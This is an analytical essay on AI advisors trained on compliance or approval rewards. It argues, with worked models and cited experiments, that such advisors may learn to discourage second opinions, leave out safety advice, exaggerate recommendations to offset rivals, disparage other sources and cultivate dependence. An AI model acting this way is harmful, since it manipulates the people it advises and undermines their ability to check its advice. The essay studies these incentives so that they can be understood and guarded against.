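# AI advisors that discourage second opinions and independent verification

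## Advisors rewarded for being followed, and the ways a user can check them

An AI advisor recommends an action to a person, who then decides whether to take it. People now ask chatbots of this kind about medical treatment, contracts and investments. Developers shape a chatbot's answers partly through rewards, which are numerical scores used in training, and a developer can choose a score that rises when the user follows the chatbot's recommendation. A chatbot can raise this score by giving better advice, but also by writing answers that make the user less likely to compare its advice with anything else.

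PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026) describes a 42-year-old woman in Texas who takes weight-loss injections and, when a symptom worries her, asks ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

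A user in her position might have stomach pain and ask an assistant whether to take next week's injection. If the assistant recommends taking it, she could first ask her pharmacist, ask a different chatbot, or read the leaflet that came with the drug. She could also work it out from what she already knows, such as whether the pain began before the injections did.

### Four ways to check the advice

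Asking the pharmacist or the other chatbot gives her a second opinion, which is advice on the same question from another source, human or AI. Reading the leaflet and reasoning it out are forms of independent verification, in which she checks the advice against evidence or reasoning that the advisor did not supply. The four checks differ a good deal in how much time and effort they take and in how independent their errors are of the assistant's.

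Seeing a pharmacist or doctor is usually the expensive way to check an AI's advice. In a poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, 19% of people who had used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Even so, 58% of those who had asked about their physical health later saw a professional. This check is fairly independent because a professional has separate training and can examine the patient, but it is less so if the professional also consults a chatbot. Similarly, if a lawyer pastes a user's contract into the chatbot the user already consulted, the user is paying for the same opinion again. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about one in three of 3,152 employees of the Colombian judiciary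 had used AI systems.

Asking another AI takes seconds, but it is the least independent of the four checks. Two copies of one model share everything they learned in training, so asking the second copy only averages out the randomness in how the model picks its words. Models from different companies are only somewhat more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77. The usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

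Newer models show the same pattern. Manrique and colleagues gave 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models that failed a question agreed on the wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Asking a second chatbot can therefore alert a user to a possible error when the two disagree, but it offers only weak reassurance when they agree.

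Looking up the evidence takes time, and how independent a check it is depends on who chose the evidence. If a user asks the assistant for a source and reads it, she can catch a false citation. Manrique and colleagues had an AI judge classify 5,140 legal citations, and it rated only 53.2% as correct. Most of the rest named a real rule that did not support the claim. Reading the cited sources won't, however, show her what the assistant left out. She could search for evidence herself, but KFF points out that many search engines now return AI-written summaries, so she may get another chatbot's opinion instead.

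A user can work out the question herself for free, and if she does so before reading the assistant's answer, the assistant cannot have influenced her result. This takes skill, which people can lose through disuse (deskilling).

A few seconds of inconvenience may determine whether a user sees a second opinion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) report a forecasting game in which 69 participants could reveal a second AI's recommendation by typing a code within a time limit. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and 24.6% when it had ten. Some of the drop came from participants who tried but ran out of time, and the forecasting tasks changed along with the codes, so the figures do not isolate the effect of effort.

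Discouragement is anything an advisor says, omits or arranges that makes a user less likely to seek a second opinion or verify the advice. The assistant might tell the user that a doctor will only tell her to wait, or leave out that the leaflet lists stomach pain as a reason to call. It might also offer three follow-up questions to tap, all addressed to itself.

This definition depends on effects, regardless of motive, so it includes some good advice, such as telling a user to ignore a forum full of quack cures. Extra opinions also don't always help. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had people judge whether film reviews were positive or negative while seeing an AI's recommendation. When a second opinion always appeared beside it, people accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers, and in the first experiment their accuracy did not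 change significantly. When people could instead request a second opinion, they sometimes avoided the extra rejections.

### Three rewards for one conversation

A compliance reward rises when the user does what the advisor recommended. An approval reward rises when she rates the answer well or reacts to it favorably. An outcome reward rises when her decision turns out well, whoever's advice she took. The three can disagree about a single recommendation, here the advice to take the injection:

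| What she does next | Compliance reward | Approval reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a thumbs-up and injects; the pain was a separate illness, now untreated | High | High | Low |
| Gives a thumbs-up, then asks the pharmacist, who says to wait; she waits and recovers | Low | High | High |
| Finds the answer curt and gives a thumbs-down, but injects; the pain passes | High | Low | High |

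In the second row, the pharmacist's correction lowers the advisor's score only under the compliance reward. That effect depends largely on what the designer counts as compliance. If the assistant had recommended asking the pharmacist and she had asked, a designer using a broad definition could count that as following advice. The problem arises when the reward is based on her decision to inject or wait.

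People can prefer an advisor's advice without being more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with either a person or a language model. They preferred the model's advice, but their final donations did not differ between the two groups or from those of a group that received no advice.

An advisor trained on user approval can earn higher ratings while giving worse advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation, before learning how the purchase had turned out. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid; buying nothing scored 0. During training, satisfaction rose while the average score fell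 below zero, so simulated customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. One trained model claimed that two products had the resolution the customer needed, when neither did. Training on ratings given after customers had seen a simulated outcome largely removed the problem.

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% call it somewhat helpful. These figures measure approval, and nobody compared them with the respondents' health outcomes. Readers may also have little basis for judging whether an answer is correct. Across 11,055 legal answers, Manrique and colleagues measured a correlation of just 0.08 between an answer's relevance to the question and its correctness.

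### How a reward becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning uses such scores to shape a model's behavior. The model produces many answers, partly at random, and each receives a reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with the adjusted model.

Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Suppose half of an assistant's answers about injections end with "check with your pharmacist". Users follow 60% of the answers with that line and 70% of those without it, because some users who check change their minds. In the simplest form of the method, the answers that users followed are kept and the next version is trained to imitate them. Out of 100 answers, 30 with the line and 35 without it are kept, so each round multiplies the odds of leaving the line out by 7/6. After ten rounds 82% of answers omit it, and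 after twenty about 96% do.

The line about the pharmacist disappears because answers without it scored better. The training procedure doesn't require the model to represent the pharmacist as a rival or to aim to mislead, but the result for the user is the same as if someone had planned it. The habit can also look minor, since whether an answer closes by mentioning the pharmacist is, on its face, a point of style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, argues against dismissing this kind of training as "just style transfer" and treats style as central to its value.

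Random variation is enough in practice as well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues rewarded a small safety-trained model with simulated thumbs-up ratings. Random sampling alone turned up higher-scoring answers, and harmful habits appeared within a few rounds. In one setting the rating depended on what the user went on to do, which tied approval to compliance. The researchers also let the trained models write out their reasoning before answering. Some of it read like deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified whatever the training had rewarded. Real products raise the same concern. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which describes training on live users' reactions, reports more positive feedback but also new ways to game the reward.

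### How advice enters a decision

To say how much an advisor gains from discouragement, one needs a description of how people use advice in the first place. The standard one comes from experiments on what psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A "judge" estimates some quantity, hears an advisor's estimate, and gives a final answer. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, note that judges may take the plain average or choose whichever estimate seems better, and that they frequently take a weighted mean:

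final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

Here w, the weight of advice, runs from 0 (the judge ignores the advisor) to 1 (the judge adopts the advice outright). If the user thinks there is a 40% chance that her pain is a harmless side effect and the assistant puts it at 90%, a w of 0.65 moves her estimate to 72.5%.

Liu and Sinchaisri derive the weight from trust. Suppose the user treats her own view and the advice as two noisy readings of the same quantity. Let r_A be the variance of her own estimate divided by the variance she attributes to the advisor's. The best combination then has w = r_A / (1 + r_A), so if she thinks the advisor's variance is half her own, r_A is 2 and w is two thirds. With a second advisor, whose ratio is r_P, the rule becomes

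final estimate = (own estimate + r_A × first advice + r_P × second advice) / (1 + r_A + r_P)

These are perceived variances. An advisor that seems precise gets the weight whether or not it is precise.

In their forecasting game, participants who saw one AI's recommendation gave it a fitted weight of 0.65 and their own forecast 0.35. When they also saw a second AI's recommendation, the weights were 0.35 on their own forecast, 0.37 on the first AI and 0.28 on the second. By these figures, all of the second AI's weight came from the first AI's. The uncertainty is wide, the tasks differed between conditions, and another way of averaging the one-advisor rounds gives 0.38 instead of 0.65, so the weights are better read as an illustration than as a constant of human behavior. In the stomach pain example, with the second AI at 30%, they lower the user's estimate from 72.5% to about 56%.

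Under the formula, an advisor can gain influence in two ways without improving its advice. One is to have fewer rival opinions in the sum. If the user never asks the second AI, the first keeps the weight the second would have taken.

The advisor's other option is to lower the user's trust in her own judgment. If she thinks her own estimate is noisier, r_A rises and she gives the advice more weight. But r_P rises too, so she also gives more weight to any other advisor she hears. The advisor therefore benefits most from her self-doubt when she hears no other advisor.

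An advisor can also get users to follow it more often by making them more dependent on it, which happens only over many decisions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes this using the reliance level ε, the share of a user's decisions that currently follow the advisor. In its example, an assistant that gives driving directions is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. The driver was "free to ignore it" on every trip, but that describes only a single exchange, while ε changes gradually across all of them. Cultivation means sending messages that raise ε but make the immediate answer less useful. The advisor gives up some usefulness now for extra compliance later, so whether it benefits from cultivation depends on how much weight its objective gives to the future.

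## Why a second opinion lowers the reward of such an advisor

When a second opinion catches an advisor's mistake, the user gains and an advisor with a compliance reward loses. Some invented numbers show how large the two effects are. Suppose the woman with stomach pain faces the same choice on many occasions, to inject or to wait. Her assistant picks the right option 90% of the time. A pharmacist who hears a short description over the phone picks it 80% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 such decisions:

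| Who is right | Number of decisions |
|---|---|
| Both | 72 |
| Only the assistant | 18 |
| Only the pharmacist | 8 |
| Neither | 2 |

The assistant and the pharmacist disagree in 26 decisions. If she never calls the pharmacist, she follows the assistant in all 100 decisions and is right in 90. If she always calls, and reads up on each disagreement until she knows who is right, she is right in 98 decisions but follows the assistant in only 92. An outcome reward rises by 8 points and a compliance reward falls by 8. The amounts match because she rejects the assistant's advice only in the eight decisions where it was wrong and the pharmacist was right.

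Her calls also increase the reward for accuracy. If she never checks, an assistant that is right 60% of the time earns the same compliance reward as one that is right 90% of the time, at least until bad results discourage her. Once she checks, raising accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the number of corrections and increases compliance from 92% to 96%. Persuading her to stop calling would increase it to 100% without improving the advice.

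In practice, few users check everything, which weakens the incentive to discourage checking. If half of all users call a pharmacist, average compliance is 96%. If a closing sentence in the assistant's answers lowers that share to a quarter, compliance rises to 98%. The simple training method described earlier, which keeps the answers that users followed, would then multiply the odds of the sentence by 98/96 each round. The sentence would need about 107 rounds to go from half of all answers to nine tenths, compared with 15 rounds in the earlier example. Some other pressure in training, such as raters who dislike the sentence, could easily cancel such a small effect.

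The incentive shrinks further if the second source repeats the assistant's mistakes. Suppose she asks another chatbot that is also right 80% of the time but shares six of the assistant's ten mistakes. It can correct only the other four, so she ends up right in 94 decisions and follows the assistant in 96. An advisor rewarded for compliance therefore has less reason to discourage a check when it is less useful to the user.

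### When the rival is not worth asking

All of this assumes she can find out who is right. If she can't, and sides with each source half the time when they disagree, she is right in 72 + 13 = 85 decisions, five fewer than if she had never called. In that case, an advisor with an outcome reward would also tell her not to call, and she would do better to follow that advice.

Most users presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. A user who picks the right side in a share q of the disagreements is right in 72 + 26q decisions out of 100. That is more than the assistant's 90 only if q is above 18/26, or about 69%, because siding with the assistant every time already gets 18 of the 26 disagreements right.

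| What she does | Right | Follows the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Never calls the pharmacist | 90% | 100% |
| Calls, and flips a coin when they disagree | 85% | 87% |
| Calls, and picks the right side 80% of the time | 92.8% | 90% |
| Calls, and always finds out who is right | 98% | 92% |

Real users can fall short of the standard, because a second opinion can also lead them to reject correct advice, as it did in the film-review experiments.

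Checking also takes effort. Even a user who always finds out who is right makes 100 calls and reads up on 26 questions to correct eight decisions. When little is at stake, an honest advisor would say that checking isn't worth the trouble.

Still, an advisor with an outcome reward can often do better by explaining how to work out who is right than by telling her not to call. If the explanation moves her from flipping a coin to settling every disagreement correctly, her accuracy rises from 85% to 98%, well above the 90% she gets by ignoring the pharmacist. The same explanation raises compliance only from 87% to 92%, while keeping her from calling raises it to 100%. The two rewards therefore favor opposite advice for a user who could learn to settle the disagreement, but both favor not calling for a user who couldn't.

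### Exaggerating instead of discouraging

So far the advisor could improve its advice or keep the user away from rivals. Liu and Sinchaisri analyze another response, in which the advisor lets the user consult anyone but adjusts its own recommendation to cancel the rival's influence.

In the model, the user estimates a number, starting from her own estimate μ₀. The advisor recommends S_A, and with probability p she also consults a rival AI, which recommends S_P. The advisor tries to bring her final decision to a target r, which may be the true value or whatever value suits the advisor's owner. It must choose S_A before knowing whether she will consult the rival, but it can predict S_P. She combines her estimate with the recommendations she receives, using the trust weights r_A and r_P introduced earlier, so without the rival her decision is D₀ = (μ₀ + r_A S_A) / (1 + r_A).

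The paper defines relative trust as t = r_P / (1 + r_A), the rival's weight divided by the combined weight of the advisor and the user's own view. If the user consults the rival, her decision changes from D₀ to D₁ = (D₀ + t S_P) / (1 + t), where S_P is the rival's figure. At t = 1, D₁ is halfway between D₀ and S_P.

The advisor's loss is the expected squared distance between her decision and the target:

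(1 − p)(D₀ − r)² + p(D₁ − r)²

Choosing S_A amounts to choosing D₀. If the advisor aims D₀ exactly at the target, a consultation drags the decision toward the rival. If it aims past the target, on the side away from the rival, it misses a little when she doesn't consult and misses by less when she does. Minimizing the sum gives the best recommendation:

S_A* = r + (r − μ₀)/r_A + Δ(r − S_P)

Δ = (1 + 1/r_A) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

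The advisor's recommendation has three terms. The first is the advisor's target. The second corrects for the user's starting estimate, since she will move only part of the way toward the advice. The third, which Liu and Sinchaisri call counteraction, pushes the recommendation away from the rival's.

Suppose a shop's assistant aims to get a customer to spend $1,000 on a laptop. The customer had $800 in mind, and a rival chatbot would recommend $500. She gives the assistant's advice the same weight as her own view (r_A = 1) and the rival's advice twice that weight (r_P = 2), so t equals 1. If she never consults the rival, the assistant should recommend $1,200, and she spends $1,000. If there is an even chance that she consults it, Δ is 0.4 and the assistant should recommend $1,000 + $200 + $200 = $1,400. She then spends $1,100 if she doesn't consult the rival and $800 if she does.

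The loss that remains after this adjustment is

L* = p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] × (r − S_P)²

At t = 1, the multiplier on the squared gap simplifies to p(1 − p)/(4 − 3p). The middle column below gives the loss, p/4, for an advisor that corrects for the user's starting estimate but ignores the rival.

| Probability of consulting the rival | Loss without counteraction | Loss with the best counteraction |
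|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0 |

If the advisor does not counteract second opinions, each one lowers its reward, so discouraging them always raises its reward. If it does counteract them, its loss is greatest when two thirds of users consult a rival, then falls to zero when all of them do, because an advisor that is certain a user will consult a rival can fully offset the rival's influence. In the laptop example, it would recommend $2,200, and the customer would average that with the second opinion and arrive at $1,000.

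The advisor can therefore exaggerate instead of discouraging second opinions. If half of users consult the rival, cutting that to 20% reduces the advisor's loss from 0.100 to 0.047. But if 90% consult the rival, cutting that to 80% raises the loss from 0.069 to 0.100, and the advisor would have to get consultation below about 31% to reduce its loss. It might do better to show users the rival's answer and exaggerate accordingly.

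Disparaging the rival is a safer strategy for the advisor than keeping users away from it, because the loss rises with relative trust in the rival, t, at every consultation rate between 0 and 1. With half of users consulting, the multiplier is 0.038 at t = 0.5, 0.100 at t = 1 and 0.200 at t = 2. A rival that seems to know the user personally causes an especially large loss. Liu and Sinchaisri extend the model to a user who believes that some of what matters is specific to her and visible only to the rival. If she attributes half of the uncertainty to such facts, t in the laptop example rises from 1 to 1.67 and the multiplier from 0.100 to 0.171.

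The case for exaggeration depends on several assumptions, and discouraging second opinions becomes more attractive where they fail. The user in the model never asks why the shop is recommending a $2,200 laptop. Real users might, and rules or reputation may also stop an advisor from straying far from a sensible figure. Liu and Sinchaisri represent such limits as a penalty for departing from a benchmark recommendation. The higher the penalty, the closer the best recommendation is to the benchmark. Suppose the shop must recommend exactly $1,000. The customer then spends $900 if she doesn't consult the rival and $700 if she does, so preventing the consultation brings her spending closer to the shop's target.

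An advisor in that position can also increase its credibility, for example with a certificate or a feature that explains its answers. If a certificate raises r_A from 1 to 3, the customer spends $950 without the rival and $800 with it, although the recommendation is the same. The certificate raises her spending more when she consults the rival, so it becomes more valuable as more customers do so. This depends on what the rival recommends, however. If the rival had recommended $1,100, consulting it would have raised her spending to exactly $1,000, and the shop would have benefited.

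Exaggeration also requires the advisor to predict the rival's advice. If it can't, its loss grows by p[t/(1 + t)]² times the variance of the part it can't predict, whatever S_A it chooses. At t = 1, the formulas imply that once the standard deviation of the rival's advice is more than twice the gap the advisor expects, every additional consultation raises the total loss. The advisor then gains by discouraging consultation, whatever the current rate. The advisor's owner can predict another chatbot's advice fairly well by asking it the same question, but a pharmacist's advice is much harder to predict.

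The advisor in this model earns its reward when the decision lands near a target, regardless of what it recommended. A commission on sales works in a similar way. A strict compliance reward, which scores how close the decision comes to the recommendation, would penalize a $1,400 recommendation that led to a purchase of $1,100. In the laptop example, if the customer had an even chance of consulting the rival, the recommendation that scored highest under this reward would be about $660. That figure lies between the customer's own idea and the rival's advice. On questions with a numerical answer, a compliance reward favors telling people roughly what they would have concluded anyway.

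Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simple version of counteraction on 69 students, who played city managers forecasting figures such as the number of applications to a grant program. In the counteracting rounds, the city's own system recommended a figure as far from the true outcome as the rival AI's, but on the opposite side, and participants did not know this. In the comparison that held the rival's availability fixed, their average final error was 24.9 with counteraction and 30.3 without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, so the experiment doesn't establish that counteraction worked.

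A participant who ignored her own forecast and averaged the two recommendations would have had no error in the counteracting rounds. Participants kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess, and counteraction did not reduce the errors in those guesses. Their weights imply a relative trust of 0.39, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.60. At that level of trust and a 50% chance of consultation, the loss multiplier is about 0.026, a quarter of its value at t = 1. If ordinary users resemble these students, a rival AI lowers an advisor's reward much less than the examples above suggest.

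The experiment also shows that an advisor may be able to guess which users will consult a rival. Across the ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the rival's recommendation. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 participants obtained it neither time, 12 once and 29 both times. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it in each round, about 34 would have done so exactly once. An assistant that remembers its users could learn which ones check and exaggerate only to those users. In the model, the advisor's remaining loss comes entirely from not knowing who will check, so this would remove most of that loss and much of the advisor's reason to discourage second opinions.

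### What people do when the client can ask someone else

The recommendations in the forecasting game were fixed in advance, so it did not test what advisors choose to do. In *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein (2015) paid human advisors to mislead their clients and varied whether a second advisor was available.

The advisor saw a grid of 900 dots, 301 of them filled, and in the first three experiments was told the count. The client saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within 10. The advisor earned $5 if the client's estimate was too high by 1 to 99 dots and $10 if it was too high by 100 or more. The second advisor earned money only if the client was accurate. In the first two experiments, the second advisor could study the whole grid but did not know the count. Clients knew how their advisors were paid.

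| Experiment | Second advisor | Average exaggeration by the first advisor (dots) | Clients within 10 dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 120 | 29% |
| 1 | Present, but the first advisor did not know | 92 | 47% |
| 1 | Present, and the first advisor knew | 173 | 49% |
| 2 | None | 112 | 22% |
| 2 | Available for $2 | 173 | 40% |
| 2 | Free and automatic | 183 | 44% |
| 3 | Knows the count, costs 50 cents | 70 | 80% |
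| 3 | Knows the count, costs $3 | 115 | 46% |
| 3 | Saw the grid for 10 seconds, costs 50 cents | 142 | 16% |
| 3 | Saw the grid for 10 seconds, costs $3 | 157 | 9% |
| 4, one round | None | 46 | 23% |
| 4, one round | Present | 70 | 47% |
| 4, possibly more rounds | None | 37 | 21% |
| 4, possibly more rounds | Present | 31 | 36% |

In the first experiment, 79% of the advisors who knew about a second advisor overstated the count by at least 10 dots, compared with 51% of the others. In the second experiment, giving clients the option to buy another opinion raised exaggeration almost as much as giving them one for free. Clients still did better with a second opinion, because the honest advisor helped them more than the extra exaggeration hurt them.

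The third experiment varied the quality and price of the second opinion. Advisors exaggerated least when the second advisor knew the correct count and cost only 50 cents, by 70 dots compared with an average of 138 in the other three conditions. In the fourth experiment, nobody knew the correct count, and the first advisor could earn $5 for an accurate estimate or $8 for one that was at least 100 dots too high. When advisors expected a single round, the presence of a second advisor again increased exaggeration. When they believed that the client might return for more rounds or switch to someone else, a second advisor made no detectable difference.

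In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, an advisor who expects the client to hear an honest second opinion should exaggerate to offset it, which could explain the first two experiments. Sah and Loewenstein reject this explanation and argue that advisors used the second opinion as an excuse. On their account, a client who can ask elsewhere seems less dependent and less trusting, so advisors find it more acceptable to look after themselves. Advisors who knew about a second advisor reported trying harder to maximize their own pay, but this is weak evidence because an advisor who was exaggerating strategically would report the same thing. The stronger evidence is that advisors in the second experiment judged exaggeration less unethical when the second opinion was free and automatic.

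The third experiment provides the best evidence against the idea that advisors exaggerate strategically to offset the second opinion. Only 18% of clients bought the second opinion when it was both poor and expensive, so there was very little to offset, yet advisors exaggerated most in that condition. However, this experiment had no group without a second advisor, so the claim that even a poor second opinion makes advice worse than having no second opinion rests on comparing 157 dots with the 120 and 112 of the earlier experiments.

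In both experiments that charged for second opinions, clients were less likely to buy one if they trusted the first advisor more, but how much the advisor exaggerated made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, clients with a single advisor rated their trust in the recommendation at 2.71 out of 5. Clients who also heard a second advisor rated their trust in the first one's recommendation at 2.14, even when the first advisor did not know about the second and exaggerated no more than a solo advisor. An approval reward measures something close to trust, so the comparison alone may lower that reward too.

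These advisors could only submit a number, so they had no way to discourage second opinions. Experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira come closer to showing how human professionals penalize clients for seeking them. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four of these experiments, each with roughly 180 to 300 participants. People with experience as advisors took part in the first, and members of the general public imagined being advisors in the other three. Participants read that a client had taken their advice and had also consulted either another professional or an AI. They were less motivated to work with a client who had consulted an AI, and rated that client as less competent and less warm. This held even when the client had used the AI only for background information.

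Monash University's *Revealed* describes a scenario in which a travel agent spends an hour planning a client's trip, and the client then books through somebody else. Months later, the client returns with a new trip. Participants were less willing to spend time on the client if the earlier booking had gone to an AI agent instead of a human one. The researchers attribute this to offense at being put in the same category as a machine, and Spassova advises clients not to mention that they have consulted an AI. The clients in the study were imaginary, and the reaction may fade where advisor and client have known each other for years. A client who expects this reaction has a reason not to seek a second opinion, even if the advisor never discourages it.

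### Markets where the buyer cannot judge the service

Economists call services "credence goods" when buyers can't tell what they need, and often can't tell afterwards whether they needed what they got. Dental work and computer repairs are standard examples. A seller who both diagnoses the problem and sells the solution has a reason to recommend too much. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28% of them recommended treatment. Dentists who could offer an early appointment, a sign of spare capacity, recommended treatment more often.

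In theory, second opinions should restrain such sellers, because a customer can take an inflated recommendation elsewhere. *Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) reports a laboratory market in which allowing customers to pay for a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment. Making second opinions cheaper led customers to seek more of them but reduced overtreatment no further. Most of the reduction seems to have come from the possibility of a second visit, which is the reverse of what Sah and Loewenstein found. One difference is that a seller in such a market can lose the sale to a competitor, whereas Sah and Loewenstein's second advisors took no business from the first.

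The effect has been hard to find outside the laboratory. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021), in *On the value of second opinions*, sent undercover customers to 103 computer repair shops in four German cities, each with a computer that had two faulty memory modules. Some customers only asked for a repair. Others said another shop had found a hardware problem, and a third group said the other shop had called the problem irreparable, which was wrong. The shops fixed the computer in 76%, 68% and 79% of cases respectively, and these differences were not significant. The average price of a successful repair was €189 for customers who mentioned no other opinion, €212 for those who reported a correct diagnosis and €242 for those who reported the wrong one. Of the two higher prices, only €242 was significantly above €189.

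Bindra and colleagues suggest that a customer on a second visit looks ready to accept whatever the shop proposes, and that one who repeats a wrong diagnosis looks inexperienced. They also describe a version of the dentist experiment in which the patient mentioned having posted an X-ray on a website that offers free opinions, but had not yet received a reply. Unnecessary recommendations fell slightly, but not significantly. In *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, Baumann and Rasch (2023) model experts who make both honest mistakes and fraudulent recommendations. They find that more fraud can offset an improvement in diagnosis, even when customers can seek second opinions.

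The repair shops are a warning about what users reveal to AI advisors. A user who tells a chatbot "my doctor says it's nothing" has revealed that she already has another opinion, what it was, and perhaps how little of it she understood. An advisor rewarded for steering her decision can use all of this information to do so.

### Which of these motives an AI advisor could share

The arithmetic in the 90/80 example applies to any human or AI advisor that is rewarded for compliance, whatever it feels or plans. The results of the human experiments are harder to apply to AI advisors, because much of the human advisors' behavior had psychological causes.

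The advisors in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments seem to have needed an excuse to exaggerate, and a second opinion gave them one. Reward has no equivalent of an excuse. An AI shaped only by reward should respond to how much the second opinion affects the user's decision, so it should barely react to one that is poor, expensive and rarely bought. But chatbots also learn from a great deal of human writing, so they might reproduce the human pattern. None of these experiments tested an AI as the advisor.

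These restraints apply only partly to AI advisors. Sah and Loewenstein think that shame at being exposed held advisors back when a cheap, well-informed second opinion was available. An AI without shame would still lose reward if users stopped following its advice after catching it giving bad advice. Exposure could therefore discipline it as long as users check, but this also gives it a reason to stop them from checking. Competition for future business, which restrained advisors in the fourth experiment, would matter to an AI only if its reward counts later conversations (the subject of the next section) and users can easily switch to another advisor.

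Some human advisors showed restraint that had no visible connection to the risk of being caught. In the first experiment, about half of the advisors who knew of no second advisor overstated the count by less than 10 dots or not at all, although they could have earned up to $10 by misleading a stranger online. A compliance reward doesn't teach an AI advisor this restraint. If the advisor has any, it comes from other parts of its training, and rewarding compliance may weaken it.

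Offense is the easiest cause to rule out, because a chatbot loses no dignity when a user checks its advice against a pharmacist's. It could still learn to write as though it were hurt if users who read such replies were less likely to ask the pharmacist next time.

An AI's owner can find out in advance what a rival AI would recommend, an advantage the human advisors lacked. The AI can then offset that advice without keeping the user away from it. A doctor's opinion is harder to predict. It is also more likely to correct the chatbot, because a doctor's mistakes differ more from the chatbot's own. An AI advisor with such a reward therefore gains more by discouraging the user from seeing a doctor than from asking another chatbot.

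## How repeated advice makes building dependence pay

When a user returns to an advisor every week, a message that makes her slightly more reliant on it can raise its reward in every later conversation. The advisor gains nothing from making her dependent if she asks one question and never returns. Oberman's model of cultivation gives the conditions under which the later gain outweighs what the advisor loses by giving a less useful answer now.

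The model follows one user and one advisor through many rounds. In each round the advisor either answers, giving the most helpful reply it can, or cultivates dependence. For the woman with stomach pain, an answer might list the symptoms that should stop her from injecting. A cultivating reply might shorten the list and add that the assistant remembers everything she has told it and is available at any hour.

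### How reliance grows and fades

The reliance level ε, the share of her decisions that follow the advisor, changes from one round to the next by the rule

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) ε(t) + η (1 − ε(t))

Here δ is the fraction of her reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the message cultivates reliance, which is zero for a plain answer. A cultivating message can only change decisions that don't yet follow the advisor, so η multiplies 1 − ε. With η = 0.01, a message raises reliance from 0% to 1%, but from 50% to only 50.5%. If the advisor cultivates in every round, reliance levels off at η/(η + δ), where growth and fading balance. This is one sixth when η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If reliance never fades, it approaches 100%.

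The advisor's reward in a round is the user's approval:

answer: q + αε

cultivate: q − c + αε

The most helpful answer earns approval q, and a message that cultivates reliance earns c less. The term αε is the extra approval that comes from reliance itself. Oberman assumes that users who already defer to the advisor second-guess a given answer less and rate it higher.

The last ingredient is the discount factor γ, which measures the advisor's patience. A reward in the next round counts γ times as much as one now, a reward two rounds away counts γ² times as much, and so on. One can also read γ as the chance, after each round, that there will be another. The relationship then lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average, which is 20 rounds for a γ of 0.95.

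### The patience threshold

A cultivating message costs c at once. In the next round reliance is higher by η(1 − ε), which adds αη(1 − ε) to the reward. A round later a fraction δ of that increase has faded, and the advisor discounts what remains once more. If the advisor only answers from then on, the later rewards add up to

αη(1 − ε) × [γ + γ²(1 − δ) + γ³(1 − δ)² + …] = αη(1 − ε) γ / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

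This gain is largest when the user doesn't yet rely on the advisor at all. Setting ε to zero, equating the gain with c and solving for γ gives the patience at which a single cultivating message first pays for itself:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

Oberman proves that an advisor with γ at or below this threshold does best by never cultivating, whatever the starting level of reliance. In the paper's numerical example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and δ is 0, so γ* is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. The extra 0.01 of reliance is worth 0.09 over all later rounds at γ = 0.9, which is less than c, and 0.19 at γ = 0.95, which is more.

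Above the threshold, the advisor cultivates until too few independent decisions are left to win over. When reliance doesn't fade, the gain falls to c at

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ)

For γ = 0.95, this level is about 0.47. If the user's reliance starts at zero, the advisor's 64th cultivating message raises it past this level, and after that the advisor only answers. Reliance doesn't fade in this version of the model, so it stays where it is.

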